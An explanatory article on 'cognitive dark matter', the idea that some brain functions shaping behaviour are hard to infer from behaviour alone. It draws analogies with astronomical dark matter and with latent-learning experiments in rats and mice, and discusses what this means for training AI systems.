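# Cognitive dark matter: brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone

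## What cognitive dark matter means

Cognitive dark matter refers to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Suppose a teacher gives two pupils 5 + 7, 3 + 6 and thirty other small sums, and both answer every one correctly. One has memorised the answers, while the other works them out, for example by turning 5 + 7 into 5 + 5 + 2. However often the teacher repeats the list, the marks will not show which pupil is calculating. A sum that neither has practised, such as 48 + 37, would show the difference, because memorised sums cover the easy cases but do not extend to new ones, as Harnad points out in *Cohabitation*.

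The new sum does not fully show how a child adds. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* lists three ways of getting to 12 from 5 + 7: recalling the answer, splitting the problem into easier ones, and counting on seven times from 5. With patience, a child who counts and a child who splits can both work out 48 + 37. To tell such children apart, researchers record more than the answer. In *Effect of Finger Gnosis on Young Chinese Children's Addition Skills*, the experimenter watched each child for lip or finger movements and, if there were neither, asked how the child had worked out the sum. Children who answered quickly and said they "just knew" were classed as recalling the answer. Lip movements, finger movements and response times are also behaviour, so "behaviour alone" has to mean a particular record of behaviour, and what can be inferred depends on what that record includes.

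### Hidden causes and the records they leave

The neuroscientists Patrick Mineault and Sean Escola and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths proposed the term in March 2026, by analogy with the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity. They argue that AI systems, which learn largely from text and other products of human thought, pick up cognitive dark matter poorly, and that this would help explain why the systems excel at some tasks and fail surprisingly at others.

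*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu and colleagues, 2020) had already used "dark matter" to mean unobserved causes of what people do. One of its examples is a vending machine in surveillance footage too coarse to show it. Pedestrians still walk up to the machine, so a model that assumes people take short paths towards things they want can infer its location from their tracks. The vending machine is a cause in the street, whereas Mineault, Griffiths and Escola are looking for causes inside the head.

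Both are hidden variables, quantities that affect what an observer records but don't appear in the record. In a classroom demonstration that Harnad recalls, the psychologist D. O. Hebb showed students the numbers 7 and 2, then pointed out that their response would depend on whether someone had told them, perhaps much earlier, to add, subtract or multiply. Here the remembered instruction is the hidden variable. A latecomer who missed the instruction but hears "7, 2" and the reply "5" can work out that it was "subtract".

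Being hidden, then, is not the same as being out of reach. *Neurocognitive modeling of latent memory processes reveals reorganization of hippocampal-cortical circuits* fits a two-part model to children's addition, trial by trial, and uses it to estimate how inclined they are to recall an answer instead of computing it. The inclination rose after a training programme. (The estimate is only as good as the model, of course. Nobody saw the children recalling.)

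Mineault, Griffiths and Escola explain their argument using three variables. Hidden brain activity, X, causes both Y, the text and other data usually used to train AI systems, and Z, other behaviour that could be measured but is missing from those data. Training adjusts a model until it reproduces Y. The model doesn't have to reproduce X to do this, since a different internal process may produce the same Y, and a model that works differently may then differ from people on Z. In the example of the two pupils, X is the method, Y is the list of correct answers, and Z includes the moving lips and the answer to 48 + 37. A machine trained only on the list could reproduce every answer using a lookup table.

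The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn illustrates the same problem in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) with an imaginary box that transmits English words in Morse code. Someone who saw only the electrical blips would notice that a double blip (the letter i) usually comes before a single one (e), except after a certain longer pattern (c), when the order reverses. They could easily program a computer to imitate this pattern and still know almost nothing about how the box works. The pattern comes from an English spelling rule, so if the box transmitted German or French instead, it would disappear without any change to the wiring, but the computer would keep producing it.

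The scheme supports the claim that a model need not recover X, which is much weaker than the claim that it cannot. The three authors themselves hold that learning to predict the next word implicitly trains language models in Bayesian inference, the weighing of new evidence against prior expectations. For that function, ordinary text seems to have been enough. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly that additional finished work cannot supply what is missing, because finished papers and published code seldom preserve the failed attempts and abandoned approaches behind them. That follows if the process leaves no trace in the finished work. If it leaves some trace, more finished work may help, and how much it helps has to be worked out separately for each function.

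### The functions on the list

The August 2026 version of the proposal names six functions.

- Metacognition is monitoring one's own knowledge or performance and adjusting what one does accordingly, as when a student who feels unsure of an answer goes back to check it.
- Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch rules or strategies when the task changes, or when a habitual response gets in the way.
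- Lifelong learning means continuing to acquire knowledge and skills over the years without losing the earlier ones.
- Abductive reasoning is the leap from a set of observations to an explanation, possibly one that nobody has thought of before. Scientists depend on it for discoveries.
- Social and common-sense reasoning draws on mental models of the world. These run from what happens to a cup when someone pushes it off a table to what one person thinks another person thinks.
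- Emotional intelligence covers recognising emotional states in oneself and others, the influence of those states on behaviour, and their regulation to suit the situation. The authors leave aside whether machines can feel anything, and ask how well they read emotional cues and respond to them.

The first version also listed episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past.

### What unlimited data would settle

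Whether behaviour reveals a function depends on the kind of behaviour observed as well as the amount. If Hebb showed his class the numbers 2 and 2 and the students said "4", the latecomer could rule out subtraction but could not tell addition from multiplication, even after a thousand repetitions. Statisticians call a hidden variable or mechanism identifiable when unlimited data of a given kind would distinguish it from the alternatives. Here, the instruction is identifiable from answers to "7, 2" but not from answers to "2, 2".

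*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) distinguishes structural from practical identifiability. When structural identifiability fails, no amount of data can tell rival models apart. Practical identifiability concerns whether they can be told apart with finite, noisy data, and the remedy when it fails is to collect more. A researcher who mistakes a structural problem for a practical one will keep collecting data that cannot solve it.

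Changing the kind of test can reveal things about a system that scaling up the same test does not. Suppose a system takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output is proportional to x₁ᵃx₂ᵇ, where the exponents a and b express how heavily it relies on each. Doubling both inputs multiplies the output by 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ, so if the output quadruples, a + b must be 2. This fits a system with a = 1 and b = 1, but also one with a = 2 and b = 0, which ignores the second input. Multiplying both inputs by ten would again reveal only a + b. Doubling x₁ alone distinguishes these cases, because the output doubles in the first and quadruples in the second.

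*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the general version for behavioural tests of AI. Each test supplies one linear equation in the unknown exponents. Together the equations are log **r** = U**θ**, where **θ** lists the exponents, the rows of U describe the tests and **r** holds the measured changes. Two systems produce the same record exactly when the difference between their exponents lies in the kernel of U, meaning that U maps it to zero. Strengthening a test only rescales an existing row of U, which leaves the kernel unchanged, so only an independent test can shrink it. The theorem covers systems of this one mathematical form, which a brain may well not have, but the problem of having too few independent equations is quite general.

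Sometimes no test of the permitted kind can distinguish two mechanisms. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two small artificial networks with different wiring. In one, the units feed back into each other. In the other, signals travel down a chain in one direction only. At their response delay, both networks turn inputs into outputs with exactly the same probabilities. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output at that delay therefore gets no evidence about which network is which, however many trials they run. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.

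Recording activity inside a network is not always enough either. In a related family of networks, recordings that miss two of the units depend on those two only through the product of their reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 are indistinguishable from 0.5 and 0.64. A longer recording does not separate these cases, but intervening once to set one of the missing units does.

### Weak and strong equivalence

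Cognitive scientists had terms for this well before current AI systems. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same kind of basic operations. The terms come from Pylyshyn, who wanted theories of the mind to meet the standard of strong equivalence.

For weak equivalence there is a neat example in Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, which takes it from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each unchanged. It then receives 6 and returns 126. The rule "return the input" is finished, and a better guess is

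(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

which correctly predicts 727 for an input of 7. So far this is the story of the two pupils, with a new question exposing a wrong hypothesis. But now the programmer explains that the machine does not finish by adding n. It finishes by adding 2n − n. No input will ever bring that out, because the two rules agree on every number there is.

Flanagan was inclined to accept both rules as explanations. Buller objects that they are rival claims about the steps the machine goes through, and that only one of them is true. Accepting both does no harm if the goal is only to predict the outputs, but Buller is surely right if the goal is to know how the machine works. The problem also arises outside contrived cases, because whenever one algorithm can perform a task, indefinitely many others can too.

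According to Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, two systems are strongly equivalent only if they produce the same outputs, follow the same algorithm and use the same basic operations. Two children who both solve 5 + 7 by counting on from 5 would qualify, assuming their minds have the same basic operations. A computer programmed to count on from 5 would follow the children's algorithm but would not qualify, because its underlying operations are binary.

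Pylyshyn argued that some records of behaviour are better evidence of mental processes than others. His favourite example is a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, in which people memorised a list of one to six digits and then judged whether a further digit had been on it. Their yes-or-no answers could not show how they searched the list, but their reaction times gave some evidence. The times rose steadily with the length of the list, which suggests that people checked the digits one by one. They rose equally steeply whether or not the digit was on the list. If people stopped at a match, they would check only about half the list on average when the digit was there, so the equal slopes suggest that they check the whole list even after finding a match.

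Buller accepts the experiment but points out that reaction times can favour one algorithm over another only if a given mental step corresponds to a regular type of brain process. If the same step could be a quite different physical event each time, there would be no reason to expect it to take a consistent amount of time. Buller concludes that mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain, and that conclusion is hard to avoid if timing evidence is to support the claims cognitive scientists base on it.

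Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is too strict for comparing brains with computers, because the two need not share an algorithm. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for a looser match on seven features of problem-solving, such as trial and revision. Pylyshyn's original sense is the relevant one for cognitive dark matter, where the question is which mechanism produced the behaviour.

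### Two definitions under one name

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola define cognitive dark matter both as functions that are hard to infer from behaviour and as capabilities that are scarce in the data developers use to train AI. They use the two definitions interchangeably, although the definitions are not equivalent.

By the first definition, vision should be a clear example of cognitive dark matter, but it is not among the six functions. People recognise a bird instantly but cannot say how they did it, an example Harnad uses to show how little introspection reveals. Outside observers are not much better placed because, as Pylyshyn notes, evidence of the intermediate steps is often missing for processes as rapid and fluent as seeing. Yet AI systems have learned to recognise objects very well from enormous numbers of labelled pictures. This data was enough to teach the skill, whether or not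 it taught the brain's way of doing it.

A skill can also be scarce in training data but easy to infer from behaviour, such as a repair routine that a technician could demonstrate in full but that nobody has written down or filmed. The same may be true of some items on the authors' list. Their reason for including abductive reasoning is that its "intrinsic rarity" makes it hard to capture in datasets, which is an argument from scarcity. Metacognition fits the first definition better, since a confident right answer and a lucky guess can look identical on the page.

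If a capability is merely scarce in the usual data, more of that data will supply it, but if the usual data cannot identify the capability, someone has to collect data of another kind. An engineer may be content with weak equivalence, provided it holds across every situation in which people will use the system. A psychologist who treats an AI model as a theory of the mind needs more than that, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a close match in behaviour can make the model and the mind look more alike than they are.

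The authors describe these functions as dark to the instruments of AI, not to science. The usual training sets and benchmarks miss them, but psychologists and neuroscientists have ways of studying them. Darkness is therefore relative to an instrument, just as identifiability is relative to a kind of data. This explains why vision can stay off the list even though its mechanism is hard to infer from behaviour. It also means that a function can stop being dark without anyone learning anything new about the brain, if developers start training on a different kind of data.

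## How astronomers inferred unseen matter, and how far the comparison holds

Astronomers infer unseen matter by measuring how fast things move, calculating how much mass it would take to hold them together, and comparing that with the mass they can see. Fritz Zwicky did this in 1933 for the Coma cluster, a large group of galaxies. *A History of Dark Matter* (Bertone and Hooper, 2016) retraces his calculation. Zwicky counted 800 galaxies, assumed each had the mass of a billion suns, and put the size of the cluster at about a million light years. From these figures he worked out the cluster's gravitational energy. The virial theorem relates that energy to the average energy of motion in any system that has settled into a steady state, so he could calculate how widely the galaxies' speeds ought to vary. He got 80 km/s, but the observed figure was about 1,000 km/s.

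Galaxies moving that fast should have flown apart long ago, unless the cluster held far more mass than its light indicated. The mass required grows with the square of the speed, and Zwicky concluded that the cluster had to be 400 times denser than its luminous matter, according to *The Early History of Dark Matter*. His figure was too high because he used an expansion rate for the universe about eight times the modern one, which made the cluster seem closer and its galaxies less luminous than they are. Correcting the error shrinks the discrepancy about eightfold, but most of the mass is still missing. The speeds have held up well, even though they came from only eight galaxies.

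Other astronomers questioned whether the cluster had settled into a stable state, as the virial theorem requires. Erik Holmberg suggested in 1940 that the fastest galaxies were just passing through the cluster. Victor Ambartsumian later argued that clusters were flying apart, but in that case they would have to be younger than the galaxies in them.

### Rotation curves

Single galaxies offered a simpler test. A star stays in a circular orbit when the pull of gravity is exactly enough to keep bending its path. For a star of mass m at distance r from the centre, the pull is GM(r)m/r², where G is the gravitational constant and M(r) is the mass inside the orbit. The force needed to bend the path is mv²/r. Setting the two equal gives

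v² = GM(r)/r.

(This is exact if the mass forms a sphere, and a fair approximation for a disc.)

If a star orbits 8 kiloparsecs (about 26,000 light years) from the centre of its galaxy at 220 km/s, the formula gives about 90 billion solar masses inside its orbit. If that is nearly all the galaxy's mass, a star at 16 kiloparsecs orbits the same mass at twice the distance, so its v² is half as large and its speed should be 220/√2, or about 156 km/s. If astronomers instead measure a speed near 220 km/s there too, the larger orbit must contain twice as much mass. Another 90 billion solar masses must then lie between the two orbits, where there may be very little light.

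The example roughly matches the Sun's position in the Milky Way. *Hunting dark matter* (Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues, 2026) gives 238 km/s as the currently recommended speed, replacing the long-standing 220. The higher speed raises both masses by about 17%, but the second mass is still twice the first.

A rotation curve is a graph of orbital speed against distance. Vera Rubin and Kent Ford published an improved one for the Andromeda galaxy in 1970, using a spectrograph that Ford had developed. In 1978 Albert Bosma published curves for 25 galaxies, based on radio signals from hydrogen gas, and most stayed flat well beyond the visible stars. Rubin, Ford and Norbert Thonnard reported flat curves for ten bright spiral galaxies a few months later. Over the following decade Rubin and Ford measured hundreds more and established that flat curves are typical, as *Particle Dark Matter in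 the 1980s and 1990s* (2026) recounts. Their work is better known than Bosma's, but the radio measurements were stronger evidence because the optical ones stopped closer to the centre, where visible matter might still have been enough to explain the speeds.

However, the formula, rearranged as M(r) = v²r/G, gives a mass for any speed. An astronomer who is free to put unseen matter wherever it is needed can account for almost any rotation curve, so the curve measures how much mass is missing only if the law of gravity is right.

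### Neptune, Vulcan and modified gravity

Astronomers had already met this problem in the solar system. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle looked for it on the evening he received Le Verrier's letter and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later noticed that Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifted in a way that the known planets did not fully explain. He again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

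Le Verrier reasoned in the same way both times. Philosophers would describe his difficulty using the Duhem-Quine thesis, which *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem* (2015) applies to galaxies. A prediction depends on both a law and assumptions about what matter is present, so a failed prediction does not show which of them is wrong. Horace Babcock faced this problem in 1939, when he found surprisingly high speeds in the outer parts of Andromeda. He suggested that something might be absorbing the galaxy's light, or that "new dynamical considerations" might be needed.

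Mordehai Milgrom took up the second possibility in 1982 with Modified Newtonian Dynamics, or MOND. Newton's second law is F = ma. Milgrom proposed that at accelerations far below a₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s², the gravitational force follows F = ma²/a₀ instead. That threshold is some 80 billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface, so the change would go unnoticed in daily life. Far from the centre of a galaxy, where M is practically all the visible mass, the new rule gives GMm/r² = ma²/a₀. Since a = v²/r for a circular orbit, the distance cancels and

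v⁴ = GMa₀.

The speed is then the same at every distance, which makes the rotation curve flat without any dark matter.

The original MOND proposal had serious gaps. Bertone and Hooper note that it did not conserve energy or momentum, and that Milgrom had no way to fit it into general relativity. Later versions fixed much of this but were far more complicated. Still, flat rotation curves do not rule MOND out. *What have we learned from observational cosmology ?* (2013) points out that unseen matter could explain both the rotation curves and the motions in clusters, but so could a change in the law of gravity. More rotation curves of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, just as Hebb's latecomer could not tell from more answers to "2, 2" whether the class was adding or multiplying.

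Other kinds of evidence favour unseen matter. The Bullet Cluster consists of two clusters of galaxies that have passed through each other. Their hot gas, which makes up most of their ordinary matter, collided and slowed down, while the galaxies kept going. Astronomers can map the total mass from how its gravity bends light from more distant galaxies, and most of it is with the galaxies, not the gas. Dark matter would end up there if it passed through itself almost without friction. This is hard to explain with a new law of gravity alone, because the strongest pull should still come from the gas.

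Two further measurements are used to estimate how much ordinary matter exists. The amount of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, left over from the first minutes after the Big Bang depends on the density of ordinary matter at the time. So does the pattern of ripples in the cosmic microwave background, light that dates from several hundred thousand years later. In the units cosmologists use, the deuterium measurements of the late 1990s gave a density of 0.020, and the Planck satellite's map of the ripples gave 0.022. Although the methods are quite different, their results agree to within about 10%. Compared with estimates of the total amount of matter, these results imply that less than 20% of matter is ordinary.

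### Looking for the particles

Most physicists expect dark matter to consist of some unknown particle, and they have searched for it since the 1980s. Kahlhoefer and colleagues, reviewing the searches in November 2026, report no conclusive detection. The DAMA/LIBRA experiment has recorded a yearly rise and fall in its signal for over two decades, as might be expected if the Earth moves through a cloud of dark matter, but other sensitive experiments contradict this result under most common assumptions. The reviewers also allow that modified gravity might yet make dark matter unnecessary.

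The latest candidate comes from LZ, a ten-ton tank of liquid xenon nearly a mile underground in South Dakota. In September 2026 its researchers announced a single collision with a xenon nucleus that they struggled to explain by ordinary causes. Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) gives its significance as 2.6 sigma, which means that known backgrounds would produce something this striking about 0.5% of the time. A discovery requires 5 sigma, and the team does not claim one. The astronomy blogger telescoper points out in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?* (2026) that an event can be unlikely to come from known backgrounds without being likely to come from dark matter, so the 0.5% figure does not imply a 99.5% chance of dark matter.

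The collision was also unusually energetic. The simplest candidate particles should also have caused many gentler collisions, but LZ found none in the same data, according to *发现了暗物质？* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. LZ has since collected at least three times as much data, which should contain similar events if the signal is real.

### Testing the cognitive version

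The case for dark matter therefore rests on a quantitative law, a measured shortfall and several independent kinds of evidence that agree. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that people need certain competencies "to survive and thrive", much as galaxies need heavy dark matter to hold together, but that these competencies have proved difficult to bring out and evaluate in behaviour.

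This argument has no counterpart to v² = GM(r)/r. A driver who has got home safely every night for ten years may notice when their attention is slipping and pull over, which would be metacognition, or the road may be short and nearly empty. No equation gives the number of accidents that a driver without metacognition would have had, so the clean record does not show how much metacognition this driver has, or whether they have any. Survival shows that people cope, but it is much weaker evidence about which functions they use to do it.

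Mineault and colleagues have one measured shortfall, in how performance falls as tasks get longer. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time. People's success falls much more slowly than this formula implies. Recent AI models also beat it, but by less, and Mineault and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between models and people to cognitive dark matter. The gap may well be real, but the formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk, which need not be true of thinking, and the size of the gap does not show what causes it. The possible causes they mention are learning during the task, sudden insight, the benefit of setting a problem aside, and metacognition.

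The authors' argument about AI faces the same choice as the cases of Neptune and Vulcan, between unseen matter and a different law of gravity. A system that learns from the visible products of thought and then falls short of people is a little like a galaxy simulated from its visible stars alone, which flies apart. The system may lack data about hidden mental processes, as the authors believe. But the data could also be good enough and the system's way of learning from them at fault, which would correspond to a change in the law of gravity. The authors acknowledge that other researchers are trying new algorithms and architectures, but would themselves keep the current methods and change the data.

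We cannot tell from a list of failures which of these explanations is right. Researchers could at least test the proposed remedy by training the same model with and without data on mental processes and comparing the results. The suggested first milestone is to collect about 500 hours of brain recordings before anyone pays for far more.

Neuroscientists have better prospects of getting independent evidence than astronomers do. Astronomers cannot remove the dark matter from a galaxy to see whether its stars fly off, but neuroscientists can record brain activity during problem-solving, and in animals they can silence particular groups of cells and see what changes. If silencing some cells abolished an animal's ability to judge its own accuracy but left its other skills intact, that would be better evidence for a separate function than success at surviving and thriving.

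Mineault and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe brain recording as "measuring it directly", where "it" is the hidden brain activity. Kahlhoefer and colleagues explain that even with a dark matter detector, physicists reconstruct the energy of a collision from signals such as light and heat, using a model of how the detector responds, rather than observing it directly. Brain scanners require the same kind of reconstruction. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, from which researchers infer the activity of nerve cells, and they need a further inference to say that the person was, for instance, doubting an answer.

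The two cases also differ in what remains unknown. Astronomers have a good estimate of how much dark matter there is but do not know what it is. Psychologists have names and tests for metacognition and cognitive flexibility but cannot say what share of human success depends on each.

In this respect cognitive dark matter is closer to what Zwicky had in mind, which was cold stars, solid bodies and gas, all familiar things too faint for the telescopes of his day. In 1971 researchers found some of the gas by detecting X-rays from galaxy clusters, which optical telescopes cannot pick up, but they concluded that the hot gas made up less than 2% of the mass needed to hold the clusters together. Similarly, a brain recording might reveal a function that the usual data miss, but that function might be far too minor to explain why AI systems fail where people succeed.

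### Earlier uses of the metaphor

Mineault and colleagues cite three earlier works that use "dark matter" for something about the mind. In the oldest, *Domain-Specific Knowledge as the "Dark Matter" of Adult Intelligence* (2000), Ackerman questions the claim that middle-aged adults are less intelligent, on average, than young ones. Ackerman tested 228 educated adults aged 21 to 62 and found that the middle-aged knew more in many domains. According to Scientific American's *When Does Intelligence Peak?*, these domains included art, law and electronics, but scores in physics, chemistry and biology fell with age. Most intelligence tests leave out this kind of expertise because their designers had schoolchildren in mind. But it is not hard to infer from behaviour once someone writes a test for it. Any decent exam on the heart, for example, would reveal a surgeon's knowledge of it.

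*Dark, Beyond Deep* uses the term for what a picture does not show: what objects are for, how physics constrains them, what causes what, and what people intend and prefer. One of its photographs shows a dog standing on a glass table. The glass is hard to detect, but a person infers that it is there because otherwise the dog would be floating. How dark something is depends on how much common sense an observer has to add to what is visible. Recognising a face takes little, while recognising a chair takes more because chairs vary so much in appearance. The liquid inside a closed kettle is hidden, so an observer can infer it only from knowledge of kettles. Something dark in this sense can still be easy for a person to infer.

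*Social Neuro AI* (Bolotta and Dumas, 2021) uses "dark matter" to describe social interaction, which Bolotta and Dumas consider essential to advanced intelligence and largely unexplored in AI. They criticise researchers for tending to treat intelligence as the achievement of a solitary agent exploring the world. They took the metaphor from Schilbach and colleagues, who applied it to social neuroscience in 2013. In both fields it refers mainly to neglect, since anyone can observe two people talking, though studying them may take different equipment. Researchers had to record two people's brains at once, for example, to find that their brain activity synchronised while they spontaneously imitated each other's hand movements.

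## Rats and mice that know more than they show

An animal can learn something but give no sign of it until circumstances change, sometimes much later. Psychologists call this latent learning. It means that an animal's performance may be a poor guide to what it knows.

*Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes the same problem in babies. Infants do not usually reach for a hidden object until they are about eight months old, and the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that younger infants do not know the object still exists. Later researchers measured how long babies looked instead, and found that five-month-olds looked longer when a screen lifted and the object behind it had vanished, which suggests that they had expected it to be there. Reaching takes some skill with the hands, so Piaget's test made the babies seem to know less than they did.

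### Tolman and Honzik's maze

The psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known experiment on latent learning in 1930. They put each rat through a maze once a day and counted its errors. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, a second group never did, and a third found food only from day 11.

Errors fell steadily among the rats that always found food. The rats that never found any improved a little but kept making many errors, and the third group did much the same for the first ten days. The third group first found food at the end of the run on day 11, so day 12 was the first run that the food could have affected. A textbook graph from Macmillan shows the group's errors dropping sharply that day. After a single meal in the maze, these rats did as well as the rats that had eaten there every day, according to another Macmillan textbook.

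If rats learned a maze only through reward, one rewarded run would not be nearly enough to explain this, because the first group had needed many. The third group must have learned a good deal about the maze during the ten days without food. Tolman proposed that the rats had built up a kind of map of the maze but had no reason to take the direct route until there was food at the end of it.

### What the behaviourists could say

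Everyone in the debate agreed that rats make fewer errors with practice, but they disagreed about why, as *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains. According to stimulus-response (S-R) theories, learning strengthens the connection between a stimulus, such as the sight of a junction, and a response, such as turning left. Tolman compared this to a telephone switchboard. According to a former student quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning*, he told students that the theory needed an O, for "organism", between the S and the R, and that the R should be a B, for "behavior", which made it the "SOB theory".

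The simplest version of the theory, in which food alone strengthens the connections, cannot explain the maze results. If it were correct, the third group would have started on day 11 roughly where the first group started on day 1.

Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist, had a better answer available. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how Hull explained behaviour using intermediate quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive, each tied to something observable. In his later theory these multiply, roughly as

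tendency to respond = habit × drive × incentive.

Suppose that after ten days a rat's habit of taking the right turns has a strength of 0.8, its drive is 1, and an empty goal box provides an incentive of only 0.1. The tendency is 0.08. If food raises the incentive to 1, the tendency jumps to 0.8 overnight, although the habit has not changed at all. (The numbers are invented, but they show how the theory can produce a sudden improvement without a map.)

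This still requires the habit to have grown to 0.8 without food. Hull's defenders could say that the rats had some other reward, such as getting out of the maze at the end of each run. The slight improvement among the unfed rats fits that suggestion. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, which reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks, lists as a persistent error the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and it seems right to call this an error. But a theorist who can assume an unseen reward wherever one is needed can explain almost any result, just as an astronomer who can put unseen mass anywhere can explain almost any motion.

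The behaviourists had a reasonable defence of reinforcement, but in making it they accepted the distinction between learning and expression. Hull's equation separates what the rat has learned (habit) from what it shows (the tendency to respond).

Their case against the map was stronger. A rat that had memorised a string of left and right turns could make as many errors as a rat with a map, so we can't tell from error counts whether a rat has a map. Starting the rats from a different side of the maze would be a better test, because a memorised string of turns would then send them the wrong way. Tolman's contemporaries Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl wrote in 1954 that his experiments were "embarrassments" for the stimulus-response school, but they considered his maps little more than metaphors.

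Delmore (2025) goes further in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, arguing that Tolman never meant a real map inside the animal. Tolman hardly mentioned the maps in the last twelve years of his career, and he called his theoretical concepts "merely an aid to thinking". But in 1948 he wrote that something like a map "gets established in the rat's brain", which is not easy to read as only a figure of speech.

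### Mice without the lick tube

In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) tested what mice had learned by removing a reward, whereas Tolman and Honzik had introduced one. They trained thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone, the target, and to hold back after another, the foil. Each day they ran 20 to 40 probe trials, in which they removed the tube so that no reward was available, and recorded whether the mice still licked.

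A lick after the target tone counts as a hit, and a lick after the foil tone as a false alarm. Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the 14 mice licked after almost every tone when the tube was present, as if they could not tell the two tones apart. When the tube was absent, they licked after nearly all the targets but few of the foils.

| Task and stage | Hits, reward available | False alarms, reward available | d′ | Hits, probe trials | False alarms, probe trials | d′ |
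|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licking, trials 0–500 | 82% | 78% | 0.1 | 36% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Licking, trials 1,500–2,000 | 96% | 81% | 0.9 | 93% | 19% | 2.4 |
| Lever, trials 1,500–2,000 | 95% | 80% | 0.8 | 87% | 38% | 1.4 |

The discrimination index d′ ("d-prime") summarises how well an animal tells two stimuli apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the tube present, the group's rates in the middle row give 1.75 − 0.88 = 0.87. Without it, they give 1.48 − (−0.88), or about 2.35.

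d′ separates discrimination from general willingness to respond. It assumes that each tone makes an impression on the mouse, stronger on some trials than others, and that the mouse licks whenever the impression passes a threshold. A mouse that becomes more cautious raises its threshold and licks less after both tones, but the distance between the average impressions, which d′ measures, stays the same. Without the tube, false alarms fell to 19% while hits stayed at 93%. If the mice had merely become more cautious, the same drop in false alarms would have brought hits down to about 50%.

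Kuchibhotla and colleagues also calculated d′ for each mouse in the probe trials and in the rewarded trials before and after them. The average was 0.40 before the tube was removed, 2.46 without it and 0.53 after it was put back. Practice cannot explain the rise, because the score fell again within the same session.

They followed seven of the mice throughout training. In probe trials these mice reached an expert standard after an average of 1,765 trials of training, but with the tube present they needed 4,728. The slowest mouse took four times as long as the fastest to become an expert when reward was available, but less than twice as long in the probe trials. An experimenter who saw only the rewarded trials would have thought that some mice learned much more slowly than others, when they were mostly slower to show what they had learned.

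Three pieces of evidence suggest that the tube's temptation for a thirsty mouse is not the whole explanation. During the first 500 trials, removing the tube made the mice lick less, but they still could not tell the tones apart, so the removal does not produce discrimination by itself. In another version, where mice pressed a lever and the tube appeared only briefly to deliver the water, false alarms still fell by half in probe trials. Rats that could move freely, with a food cup always in place, showed a similar pattern. They spent 61% of the test period at the cup after a signal for food and 50% after a signal for no food. When the experimenters stopped delivering food, the figures were 70% and 31%.

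Kuchibhotla and colleagues suggest that mice may lick after a tone they know will bring no water because they are impulsive or because they are exploring. In support of impulsivity, the mice responded faster when reward was available. Licking after every tone was also a reasonable policy, since it brought in the most water early in training.

Probe trials are themselves behaviour, as Moore and Kuchibhotla acknowledge. They also report a trace of the hidden learning in the ordinary rewarded trials. Well before the mice stopped licking after the foil, they began to hesitate before licking. Detecting this requires recording when the mice licked, not only whether they did.

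### Recording from the auditory cortex

The same laboratory then looked for the knowledge in the brain, and Céline Drieu, Kuchibhotla and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2025. According to the OneNeuro Initiative's *Brain imaging reveals surprises about learning* (2025), they recorded neurons in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, from the start of training on a similar two-tone task. The mice learned within 20 to 40 trials but kept licking at the wrong times long afterwards.

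The earlier mice needed 4,728 trials to become experts with the tube present, which would put brain activity ahead of behaviour by a factor of more than a hundred. But this comparison favours brain activity, because it sets the first signs of learning in one group of mice against mastery in another, and even in probe trials the earlier mice took 1,765 trials to master the task.

*Revealing latent knowledge in cortical networks during goal-directed learning*, a conference abstract by Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) on an earlier stage of the work, gives more detail about the cells. The researchers used a microscope to track calcium, which rises when a neuron fires, in the same neurons over many days. Some neurons first responded to the target tone but shifted within 400 trials to firing at the time of the reward. Others responded to the foil, and quickly came to respond more strongly. These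 changes matter because neurons in the auditory cortex respond differently to different tones in any case, so a difference alone would not show that the mouse had learned what the tones meant.

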